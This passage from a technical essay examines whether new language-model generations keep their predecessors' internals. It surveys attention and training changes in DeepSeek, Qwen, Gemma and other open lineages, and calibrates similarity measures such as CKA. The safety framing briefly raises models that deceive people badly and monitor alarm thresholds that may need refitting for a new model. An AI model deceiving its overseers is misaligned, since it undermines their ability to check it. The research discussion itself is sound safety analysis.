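This objection is serious because it is ordinary induction. If representations stayed similar through several quite different changes of recipe, that is some reason to expect them to stay similar through the next. The objection also rules out a crude form of the argument, in which any change to the recipe cancels the evidence.

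On this view, the evidence supports continuity only to the extent that the models tested include the changes developers are now making. Predicting the next word, filling in missing patches of an image and matching a photograph to its label are different objectives, but each rewards a network for capturing the structure of the data it is given. Reinforcement learning on long tasks instead rewards a model for the outcome of its own actions. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models trained to predict text, so the similarity they found can't show what reinforcement learning on long tasks does.

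*Convergence Without Understanding* proposes that models converge in how they represent their inputs but not in the computations that turn those representations into decisions. If so, the optimist could be right about representations while the sceptic is right about the computations, which matter most for safety.

A sceptic could always reply that the range is too narrow, because every successor contains something nobody has tested. The reply is persuasive only if the sceptic names a particular change and gives some reason to think that it affects the relevant part of the model.

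### Smooth performance and broken lineages

AI capabilities have often improved fairly smoothly, but forum debates about whether today's approach will lead to human-level AI have produced a good reason not to infer that the models have changed smoothly too. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argued that large language models were approaching a plateau. Progress since then has gone against that forecast, but the argument about lineages doesn't depend on it.

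The best technology of one period need not descend from the best technology of the period before. Nobody arrived at the car by breeding better horses. Early cars were only a little better than horses, however, so travel speeds didn't leap when people switched. A new approach typically starts out worse than the established one, and people adopt it about when it becomes slightly better. If the old approach performs at level $f(t)$ and the new one at level $g(t)$, the best available performance is

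$$\max\big(f(t),\,g(t)\big),$$

which has no jump at the crossing point, even though the technology behind it changes completely.

AI has already been through something like a change of recipe. In 2019 one of the most impressive systems was MuZero, which mastered games by playing them. Attention then shifted to language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. People who agree that this shift caused no great break in benchmark trends still disagree about how much it changed the problem of making AI safe.

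Most changes in AI, however, have been smaller than the change from horses to cars. Machine translation systems used the attention mechanism about three years before the transformer. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, participants introduced 21 separate innovations, which touched almost every part of the model and together cut the training time by a factor of 15. Small changes can still add up. If each of 18 changes turned a representation by 5 degrees in the same direction (invented numbers again), neighbouring versions would have a cosine similarity of 0.996, but the first and last would have a similarity of 0. How much successive models differ therefore depends heavily on how many such changes a developer puts into one release.

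*Continuity Assumptions* defends the gradual view. If change is continuous, there will be systems in between, such as models that try to deceive people but do it badly, and developers can learn from these before the dangerous ones arrive. This helps only if developers build and study the in-between systems. In the comments, the post's author doubts that learning within one model, scaling, and changes of architecture are very different kinds of movement. If that is right, premise 3 would be much weaker. But the post describes such expectations as deep-seated intuitions that single observations rarely shift, so it is hardly independent evidence. A reader on another forum responded that progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was clearly a discrete step.

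A 2026 essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, pictures AI systems as an evolutionary tree. Current chatbots share a recent common ancestor with each other and a much older one with everything else that descends from early neural networks. The essay applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted $T$ years has an even chance of lasting another $T$. In its usual form, the chance of a replacement within $t$ years is

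$$P(t)=\frac{t}{T+t}.$$

Nine years after the transformer, that gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The method is very rough, but it suggests that a new paradigm may not be far off. The essay also predicts that developers will turn to new paradigms only once scaling the old one stops working, which would make continuity more likely until then.

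Astral Codex Ten expects a new paradigm to start where language models stop and to improve at about the same rate. That would make capabilities easier to forecast, but it is less reassuring for safety. Developers already have the computing power to scale up a promising approach quickly, so people could have little time to study an unfamiliar kind of model before it reached the frontier.

### What could survive a change of recipe

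Existing safety methods may remain useful even after a large change to a model's internals. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to a prominent AI pessimist, Quintin Pope argues that advances in capability usually work well with existing alignment techniques. For instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should work on architectures found by simulated evolution. Pope expects difficulties of the kind that engineers routinely solve.

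With Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, Pope also argued that architecture changes are mostly "value neutral". Replacing attention with another component might make a model worse at learning from its context, but there is no obvious reason for it to make the model more hostile to users. Though their view is fairly optimistic, they see a more serious risk in another part of the recipe, changes to the training data, especially when one model prepares the data for the next. A model with a slight bias against some group might discard favourable texts about that group as implausible, and its successor would then learn a stronger bias.

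Pope cites an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters that researchers trained by adjusting only 40 numbers, and infers that models vary little inside "given similar training setups". A new generation of models may not have a similar setup, so the inference may not apply to it.

Developers apply RLHF afresh to each model, so it can work on a successor that doesn't resemble its predecessor. They can also rerun many tests of behaviour, though a score that predicted dangerous conduct in one model may not predict it in another. A conclusion about the old model that nobody has rechecked on the new one is less reliable.

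*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a forum post from 2023, describes how the inference could fail. A researcher correctly concludes that current systems are safe because of some property of how they work. Later the researcher finds a small architectural change that removes a limitation, but doesn't notice that it also removes that property. The researcher still thinks of the system as a language model with a minor tweak, and so believes it is safe.

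The scenario shows that a small change could matter, but not that it probably will. The claim in the post's title is also too strong. One reader objects in a review below the post that existing systems probably share some important algorithms with the human brain, and that a system trained to predict agents' decisions might become an agent. The post's assumption that language models could not become generally capable looks much less plausible now than in 2023. The reviewer still agrees that successfully aligning present systems doesn't show that alignment is solved in general.

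The post *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* recommends that AI safety researchers look for results simple and general enough to outlast the framework in which they were first stated. Its example is Emmy Noether's 1918 proof that every symmetry of the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. The principle carried over to quantum mechanics, although the proof, which covered only classical systems, did not.

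Its cautionary example is Chris Olah's interpretability team, which studied image networks and then, in the post's judgement, restarted from roughly "square zero" on transformers. The post suggests at least looking for principles or tools that work on both image and text models, and on both transformers and convolutional networks, the older design for images. Researchers can check that with existing models, before they know what the next recipe will be.

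## What successive releases changed and what they kept

How much a new model differs from its predecessor depends partly on what its developer changes. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, publish a good deal about these changes.

The most visible changes are to attention. For every token it reads, a standard transformer stores a key, used to compute the token's relevance to later tokens, and a value, which holds the information passed on to them. The store grows with the length of the text, and the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the length. Both are manageable in a short chat but become very large when an agent works for hours through a large collection of documents. Most new designs try to reduce this memory and computation without making the model worse, which is some reason to expect the new model to do the same job in a similar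 way. But developers check whether the model got worse mainly with benchmarks, which can't establish whether its internal computation stayed the same.

### Attention designs since 2022

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, compiled 59 release records from 14 lineages, each a series of models from one developer. They class a model as hybrid if it combines at least two ways of using earlier text, for example full attention in some layers and attention to a short window in others. They could not classify one of the 59 releases, Kimi k1.5, because its developer disclosed too little.

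| Period | Classifiable records | Hybrid | Lineages with records | Lineages with a hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 (36%) | 12 | 5 |
| 2026, to September | 27 | 17 (63%) | 12 | 9 |

Six of the 17 hybrids in 2026 are Qwen releases, so the records don't represent 17 independent decisions. The last two columns count lineages from the same inventory instead of records, and the rise is still large.

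The label covers both small and large changes. Five of the 17 mix full attention with attention to a short window of recent text, as Gemma 2 did in 2024. Three combine different ways of selecting or compressing earlier tokens. The other nine replace about three quarters of their attention layers with a fixed-size memory that the model updates as it processes text, a much bigger departure from the original transformer.

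Tan and colleagues picked the models by hand, and their inventory covers only attention. Some of their dates may be when a model's technical report came out rather than when the model was released. They list Gemma 4 under July 2026, but Raschka had added it to his comparison of architectures by 2 April.

They conclude that attention designs are diversifying rather than converging. Lineages don't move steadily in one direction either. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used a hybrid with fixed-size memory in 2025, returned to full attention in M2, and then mixed full and sparse attention in M3. Huh and colleagues hypothesize that different designs lead to the same representations, so this diversity doesn't refute them, but their hypothesis now has to hold across a wider range of designs than in 2024. The range is still limited, since all eleven of the high-performing open-weight models that Tan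 and colleagues compared can look up individual earlier tokens in some way.

### DeepSeek

| Release | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | Compresses each token's key and value before storing them |
| V3 | December 2024 | Keeps V2's attention; also learns to predict beyond the next token |
| R1 | January 2025 | Adds reasoning training to V3's base model |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | A small "indexer" scores earlier tokens, and attention reads only the top scorers |
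| V4 | June 2026 | Alternates layers that merge every 4 tokens and select among the results with layers that merge every 128 and read them all |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Layers share stored keys and values; the upper half of the network skips most of the prompt |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes changes outside attention. Each transformer layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back. V4 widens this stream to four parallel copies and keeps training stable by restricting how the layers mix them. DeepSeek also trained most of V4's weights with Muon, a newer optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights).

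Much else stayed the same. V4 has V3's tokenizer with a few extra special tokens, V3's additional prediction objective, and V3's expert design with small adjustments. The larger V4 model has 61 layers, as V3 did, and DeepSeek built V4's training data on top of V3's. Post-training largely followed V3.2. DeepSeek adapted V3.2's methods to train separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and coding. It then made one big change, replacing V3.2's stage of mixed reinforcement learning with one in which a single model learns to imitate all the specialists.

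*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that DeepSeek trained from scratch, although its name suggests a small update to V4-Flash. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice V4-Flash's 284 billion, with a different number of layers and a wider hidden state. It also has a lookup memory with another 196 billion parameters, which V4-Flash didn't have. The new model can read images too, which were part of its training data from the start.

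In post-training, by contrast, DeepSeek deliberately introduced no new algorithms and attributes essentially all of the gains at that stage to better and more varied training tasks. A developer can therefore truthfully report that its post-training method hasn't changed even though the model was trained on very different tasks. The tasks may well affect the model's behaviour more than the algorithm does.

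The new base model scored higher than the old one on some tests and lower on another. Its score rose from 69.5 to 79.4 on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 68.3 to 74.1 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. It fell from 85.7 to 80.2 on MGSM, which poses school mathematics problems in several languages. These are only benchmark differences, but they look more like a changed mix of abilities than the effect of another increase in scale.

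### Qwen

An attention layer runs several lookups, called heads, in parallel. Alibaba's Qwen models first cut back on these heads and later replaced most of the attention layers.

| Release | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | September 2023 | Full attention; every head stores its own keys and values |
| Qwen2 | July 2024 | Groups of heads share keys and values |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | Keeps Qwen2's type of attention |
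| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | Replaces three of every four attention layers with a fixed-size memory, Gated DeltaNet |
| Qwen3.5 and 3.6 | February and April 2026 | Keep the three-to-one pattern |
| Qwen3.8, 27B and 2.4T | August 2026 | Keep the three-to-one pattern |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Replaces the remaining full attention with sparse attention |

Gated DeltaNet keeps its memory in a matrix $S$. When a token arrives with key $k_t$ and value $v_t$, the layer lets the old memory fade, checks what the memory now returns for that key, and writes only a correction:

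$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\big(v_t-\alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\top}k_t\big)^{\top}.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the memory the layer keeps, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly it writes the new value. Suppose the memory is a single number, 10, and the key is 1. With $\alpha=0.9$, the memory shrinks to 9. If the new value is 12 and $\beta=0.5$, the layer closes half of the gap between 9 and 12 and stores 10.5. The layer can no longer retrieve the 10 or the 12, which is why Qwen keeps one layer in four that can retrieve individual tokens.

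In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team compared 25-billion-parameter models that differed in their attention layers. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8 on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for full attention. The hybrid scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (54.0 against 49.4), but lower on EvalPlus, a programming test (49.7 against 51.0). So a change in architecture alone, with size fixed, can change what a model is relatively good at.

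Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has more design changes than its sibling models. Besides sparse attention, it has a residual stream with four branches and a large lookup table for short sequences of tokens, and it was trained with the Muon optimiser. Its design differs so much from that of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model that comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of scale, even though both are numbered 3.8.

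It is also a well-documented case of progress with less scale. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens. Flash-Next uses 6 billion parameters per token, where the flagship Qwen3.5 model used 17 billion, and it trained on about a third as many tokens:

$$\frac{6}{17}\times\frac{1}{3}\approx 0.12,$$

or about a ninth of the computation. Its base model still beats the earlier flagship's on eight of fourteen benchmarks and trails by at most 2.6 points on the others. Nearly everything that kept performance level must have come from the recipe.

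The Qwen team could reuse its method for choosing training settings, but not the formula it had fitted for Qwen3.5. That formula, a scaling law, used results from smaller training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. The new architecture and optimiser shifted those settings, so the team had to fit the formula again. The refitted formula predicted that larger batches and a higher learning rate would work better, and separate tests confirmed both predictions. Safety measurements, such as the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm, could easily need similar refitting.

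The Qwen team also tried removing positional encoding, which gives attention each token's position in the text, from the full-attention layers. The versions with and without it looked almost the same during pretraining, but after post-training the one without it was much more likely to generate text without stopping, so Qwen kept the encoding. A change of architecture can therefore alter a model's later behaviour even when it makes little visible difference during pretraining. Upstage chose a similar hybrid design for Solar Open 2 but removed positional encoding entirely.

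### The arrival of MoE and reasoning training

Among the open lineages, Mistral released an MoE model, Mixtral 8x7B, in December 2023. DeepSeek followed with V2 in May 2024, Meta with Llama 4 in April 2025, and Qwen with the two MoE models in Qwen3 in May 2025. Google released its first MoE Gemma model in 2026 as part of Gemma 4, but the other four Gemma 4 models, including the largest, are dense.

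The term "MoE" covers quite different designs. DeepSeek V3 uses nine small experts per token in nearly every layer, while Llama 4 Maverick uses two large ones in every other layer. A later section covers how a router and experts affect a model's internals.

Reasoning training spread faster. OpenAI produced o1 in late 2024 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both were separate from their developers' ordinary models. By 2026, reasoning was often a setting in the main model. DeepSeek V4 has three levels of reasoning effort, and Gemma 4 has a thinking mode.

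The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, and names the thinking mode as a significant difference. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, only slightly more than Gemma 3's 27 billion. Yet the score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose from 20.8 to 89.2, and the rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 110 to 2,150. A Gemma 4 model with about a tenth as many parameters as the 27-billion Gemma 3 model roughly matches it. The thinking mode surely accounts for much of the improvement, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from those of better data and other changes. A later section discusses whether reasoning training adds new mechanisms or draws on old ones.

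Developers publish little about how much of their computing power goes to reinforcement learning. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, June 2025) reported that labs generally spent little on it compared with pretraining. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026), the coding company Cursor has since disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. That source is a marketing blog repeating Cursor's statement, and it extends the claim to frontier labs in general, for which one specialised coding model is not enough evidence. The share has probably grown a lot since mid-2025, but there is no good public figure for frontier models.

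### Changes in the training data

Developers also change the training data for most new generations. For V4, DeepSeek added more long documents, such as scientific papers, and more multilingual text. It also added records of agents at work in a later stage of pretraining. For V4.1-Flash, it increased the training data from about 32 trillion tokens to 45 trillion, with one token of mixed image-and-text data for every seven of text alone. It also included more recent code.

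Upstage instead selected data for Solar Open 2 from a pool of 20 trillion tokens, keeping 10 trillion for the main stage of training. It made more than 80% of the mixture English and gave mathematics and code at least 15% each. In a test with a 10-billion-parameter model and the same number of tokens, the new data recipe beat the old one on every group of benchmarks, with the largest gains in code and mathematics.

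According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 60% of the training mixture is synthetic. Synthetic text usually comes from other models, so training on it can make a new model resemble them. Developers rarely say exactly which models generated the text.

### Closed models

Outsiders know much less about the most capable models. The attention survey covers 14 lineages, but not GPT, Claude or Gemini. Google's Gemma 4 report ranks models by human preference and lists the type and size of every open model, but it shows only dashes for the type and size of Claude Fable 5, which ranks first.

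According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and all of its gains over 18 months came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. This is the research firm's claim, not a disclosure by OpenAI. If it is right, GPT-5 inherited far more from a 2024 model than its name suggests. The reverse is true of V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, whose names suggest far more inheritance than there was. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining. A new base model would end this inheritance, but outsiders might not be able to tell when from the product name.

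### The inheritance view

A successor may also resemble its predecessor because its developer reuses parts of the older model. This explanation doesn't depend on whether models converge.

A developer starting a new frontier model already has working code, a cleaned collection of text, a tokenizer, training tasks, graders for those tasks and a team that knows how to use them. Replacing any of these costs money and risks a failed training run, so developers tend to replace only what they have a reason to replace. On this view, two models of similar size, whether small or enormous, could be very alike or quite different depending on how much their development had in common. Findings about the old model should hold for the new one to the extent that they depend on something the developer kept.

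The most direct way for a new model to inherit from an earlier one is to continue training the same weights, as R1 did with V3. Solar Open 2 reused only 2.3% of its weights, even though it has the same tokenizer, number of layers (48) and hidden size (4,096) as Solar Open 1. Upstage copied the parts whose shape and function still matched, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors and one expert that every token uses. It started the 320 other experts in each layer from scratch because the earlier model had only 128, and the two sets didn't match one to one.

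Even this small amount of copying sped up early training. In a test with a 200-billion-parameter version, the model with the copied weights reached a given training loss after 12.6 billion tokens, while one with random starting weights needed 21.5 billion. The advantage was still growing at that point. But the saving of about 9 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the 12 trillion used to train Solar Open 2, and the test doesn't show how much of Solar Open 1 was still recognisable at the end of training.

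The design of GLM, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has changed very little across its main releases. GLM-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 all have 744 billion parameters and use 40 billion of them per token. Tan and colleagues record the same type of sparse attention in 5, 5.2 and 5.3, and 5.2 and 5.3 also share a base design in which some layers reuse the selections made by earlier ones. The identical sizes would have allowed Z.ai to keep training one set of weights, but they don't prove that it did. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in the same month as GLM-5.3, has a different design, with 320 billion parameters and a fixed-size memory in 34 of its 45 layers.

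Gemma 4 likewise keeps Gemma 3's ratio of five windowed attention layers to each full one in all but the smallest of its five models. But the 12-billion-parameter model has no separate networks to turn images and sound into vectors for the rest of the model. Even in a conservative generation, how much a model inherits can depend on its size.

**Other models' outputs.** In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). DeepSeek used a version of this to merge V4's specialists. The student writes its own answers, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined earlier, between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, with the student in the place of $p$:

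$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}).$$

This direction penalises a student for doing what the teacher wouldn't do, but only mildly for failing to learn what the teacher would do. If the teacher gives two answers equally often and the student learns only one, the penalty is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. In the other direction, the penalty would be infinite. So distillation can pass on part of the teacher's behaviour and lose the rest.

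There is good evidence that distillation makes models more alike. In the astronomy experiments described earlier, the larger DINOv3 students became more like their teacher and less like other families of models. But V4's teachers were specialists trained from V4's own base model, so imitating them passes abilities between models of the same generation and transfers nothing from V3.2. To inherit anything from V3.2, V4 would have to train on text that V3.2 wrote. DeepSeek also limited this kind of transfer for V4.1-Flash by removing text from less capable models when it added little information.

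Developers can also use one model's failures to make its successor behave differently. DeepSeek collects cases in which its latest model failed the company's employees, reconstructs the situations and turns them into training tasks for the next model. A tester who knows the old model's typical mistakes may therefore find that the new model no longer makes them, and learn little from this about any new mistakes.

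### How much has really changed?

A supporter of the inheritance view can point out that the most basic parts of a language model are old. Raschka's remark about GPT-2, mentioned earlier, supports this. Models now encode positions differently, share keys and values between heads, and use a slightly different function inside each layer, but he asks whether developers have mostly been "polishing the same architectural foundations".

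The remark is fair for the models it covers, the latest of which are from 2025. It fits less well for models that replace three quarters of their attention layers with a fixed-size memory. It is also weaker evidence of continuity than it may seem, because GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, while DeepSeek V3 can solve hard mathematics problems. If models that differ this much count as structurally similar, structural similarity doesn't tell us much about how the next model will behave.

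In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and well-chosen training settings, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of two or three to MoE, less than 1.5 to five other well-known changes combined, and perhaps two to everything else, and the upper values multiply to $3\times1.5\times2=9$. He counts longer contexts, hardware-specific engineering, data and reinforcement learning separately, and says he is far from an expert.

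Training Andrej Karpathy's small model nanochat to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes roughly guesses that this 600-fold reduction combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. His estimate suggests that most of the change lies outside the core algorithm. If data contributes the most, a developer who keeps the architecture and replaces the data has changed a lot.

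The 2026 releases make Byrnes's estimate harder to apply. In Upstage's tests, linear attention (the fixed-size memory) and the removal of positional encoding together cut the tokens needed to reach the same loss by about 17%, and three smaller changes saved 3%, 1.5% and 1%. If these savings multiply, the new architecture is about 1.3 times as efficient as the old one. But to reach a given score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the new design needed 210 billion tokens and the old one 671 billion, a factor of 3.2. The measured improvement in the algorithm therefore depends heavily on whether the comparison uses loss or MMLU scores. Qwen's reduction to a ninth of the computation within one lineage is larger still, but it may partly reflect better data, which Byrnes would count separately.

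Efficiency is a poor measure of how similar two models are. Upstage gained that 17% by changing how 36 of the model's 48 layers handle earlier text, a drastic redesign for a modest gain. One of the smaller changes improved efficiency by only about 1% but made the layer capable of a new kind of computation. It let $\beta$ in the memory equation go up to 2 instead of 1. With $\alpha=1$, a key of 1 and a new value of 0, a $\beta$ of 2 turns a stored 10 into −10. A memory that can flip its sign can track whether it has seen an odd or even number of something, which the standard version provably can't do.

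### Telling inheritance from convergence

The inheritance view explains the published record well, but perhaps too easily, because developers always keep something between releases and a supporter can attribute any resemblance to what they kept. Developers also borrow from one another. GLM-5.3-Flash combines a memory layer from Kimi with sparse attention from DeepSeek, Solar Open 2 also uses Kimi's memory layer, and Raschka finds Llama 4 very similar to DeepSeek V3. Rival models can therefore resemble each other through inheritance too, which makes it hard to use their similarity as evidence of convergence.

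The view is also less reassuring than convergence would be. If the world itself made models alike, a developer couldn't easily end the resemblance. But developers can replace inherited parts, and V4.1-Flash shows how many can change at once. Developers do know what they have reused, though, and if they published a list with each release, outside testers would know which earlier findings to check first.

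A direct test would compare a successor with its predecessor and with an equally capable rival from another developer. The successor should be closer to its predecessor if inheritance matters more, and at least as close to the rival if convergence does. The best models for this test are successors like Solar Open 2 and V4.1-Flash, whose developers discarded nearly all of the old weights and much of the old design, because a strong resemblance to the predecessor would be hardest to explain by copying.

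## How much convergence remains after controls

Comparing a successor with its predecessor and with a rival requires a similarity measure that gives low scores to models with nothing in common. Some popular measures give such models high scores, especially when they are wide or deep. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić attribute part of the apparent convergence of large models to this problem.

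### How chance raises a similarity score

Suppose that two models' activations are random noise and have nothing to do with each other. With $n$ inputs and $d$ random numbers per input in each model, the expected value of linear CKA is roughly

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

For 1,024 inputs, the CKA between unrelated random activations is 0.43 when the models are 768 units wide and 0.80 when they are 4,096 wide. When there are many more dimensions than inputs, random vectors lie almost at right angles, so each input resembles only itself. This happens in both models, and CKA counts it as agreement. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the actual baseline is usually lower, but it still rises with width. Gröger and colleagues prove that width similarly inflates CKA between models that do have something in common. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the models become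 wider, whatever their true similarity.

Depth adds to the problem. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the best score, as Huh and colleagues did. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 80-layer models have 6,400, and the best of 6,400 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

The correction estimates how high the score would be by chance for the two models in question:

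1. Compute the score as usual, matching each input's representation in one model with the same input's representation in the other.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that a caption about a lighthouse might now go with a picture of a cake. Each model's own representations stay exactly as they were, and only the pairing changes.
3. Compute the score again, and repeat with a few hundred different shuffles. The results form a null distribution, the scores that these two models would get if their representations were unrelated.
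4. Find the threshold $\tau$ that separates the top 5% of scores from the rest.
5. Rescale the original score $s$ so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect score remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the original score was the highest among many layer pairs, each shuffle must apply to all the layers at once, and the analyst must again pick the highest-scoring pair. Otherwise only the original score benefits from that selection.

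The five words in the earlier example had a CKA of 0.77. With so few words, we can test all 120 ways to pair the positions in model A with those in model B. Eleven of these pairings, including the true one, score at least 0.77. Although 0.77 looks high, it is below the threshold of 0.83, so the calibrated score is zero.

In an invented example, a pair of narrow models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a pair of larger, wider models scores 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.25, so the strong convergence with size that the raw scores suggest is due entirely to chance.

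Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned images as in the 2024 experiment. For each measure, they calculated how closely the similarity score followed the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
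| Procrustes (how well one set of points rotates onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After controls, the convergence trend largely disappears for measures of global structure, which use all pairs of inputs, but persists for measures of local neighbourhoods. A weak global trend may remain, since the correlation is still 0.45. The neighbour scores hardly change because their chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on width.

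All 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance, on both global and local measures. So language and vision models share some global structure, but more capable language models don't clearly share more of it. The models also matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge towards shared neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it. The first step of the argument for continuity, that representations grow more alike with scale, survives in this weaker form.

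### From a thousand samples to millions

Even the local result depends on which captions are available. In the set of 1,024 captions, the neighbours that a language model finds for "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" include a Welsh beach and a street in Vienna, because nothing closer is available. With a million captions, it finds other lighthouses and other places on the same Dutch island. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested whether language and vision models still agree when both have good neighbours available in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026).

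One test kept the same 1,024 queries but enlarged the collection searched for their nearest neighbours. For OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters and the vision model DINOv2, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 samples to 0.008 with 15 million. The single nearest neighbour was the same in both models for 5.8% of queries in the smallest collection and 0.1% in the largest. Longer captions, of about 500 words each, raised the scores, but the scores still fell similarly when the collection grew to one million samples.

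Some of this fall is unsurprising, since agreeing on ten items out of 15 million is much harder than agreeing on ten out of 1,024. Relative to chance, agreement rose from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. But Koepke and colleagues found that most of the few exact matches left in the larger collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. When they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of items, agreement stayed fairly stable as the collection grew. So the two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but differ on the details.

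An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, supports this. With 49 photographs per class, DINOv2's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class 46% of the time, and OpenLLaMA's, based on very detailed captions, 58% of the time. The two models' nearest neighbours were the same photograph only about 11% of the time. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car seen from the same angle, while the language model's might be a car of the same make in a different pose. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two models organise the contents of a class in fundamentally different ways. That seems a little strong, because 11% is above the roughly 2% expected if both models always found the right class and picked at random within it.

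The trend with capability, which had survived calibration, also largely vanished with a million samples. However, all the models scored close to zero in the larger collection, so any trend would be hard to detect.

The most useful result for comparing successive language models is a control from Koepke and colleagues. OpenLLaMA models with 3 and 13 billion parameters agreed on the nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, and this barely changed as the collection grew to a million items. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed 35% to 45% of the time. So a large collection doesn't always push agreement close to zero, and models of the same kind can share a lot of fine detail. But the models in each pair are different sizes from the same family, so these results show what happens when the training recipe stays nearly the same.

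Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the 2024 trend. They fitted lines to the 19 older models and used them to predict how well 36 newer ones would match DINOv2, this time with the original 1,024 samples. They scored the predictions with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

where $a_i$ is a new model's actual alignment, $\hat a_i$ is the prediction and $\bar a$ is the average for the new models. A negative value means that the line predicts worse than the average does.

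| Measure of language ability | $R^2$ for newer models |
|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 0.30 |
| ARC (school science) | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −1.75 |

Models that are better at predicting text still tend to match the vision model better, but models that are better at mathematics or logic don't follow the earlier trend. A plausible explanation is that developers have recently improved reasoning through post-training, which doesn't make a model's representations more like those of a vision model. The newer group mixes base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained on another model's reasoning, so the result can't show which change broke the trend. It does suggest that improving models in new ways need not bring the convergence that came with scaling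 them.

### Agreement among close sentences

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared language models with each other, starting with representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA ranks all pairs of sentences by distance in each of two models, then correlates the rankings. Gröger and colleagues found that RSA has a chance baseline near zero, so it avoids the main problem with raw CKA.

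Ordinary RSA gives every pair of sentences equal weight. Wu and Khosla's version can concentrate on close pairs:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}}.$$

Here $\tilde u_{ij}$ and $\tilde v_{ij}$ are the ranks of the distance between sentences $i$ and $j$ in the two models, minus the weighted average rank. The weight $W_{ij}$ is 1 if either sentence is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in at least one model, and 0 otherwise. When $k$ is large enough to include every sentence, the formula reduces to ordinary RSA.

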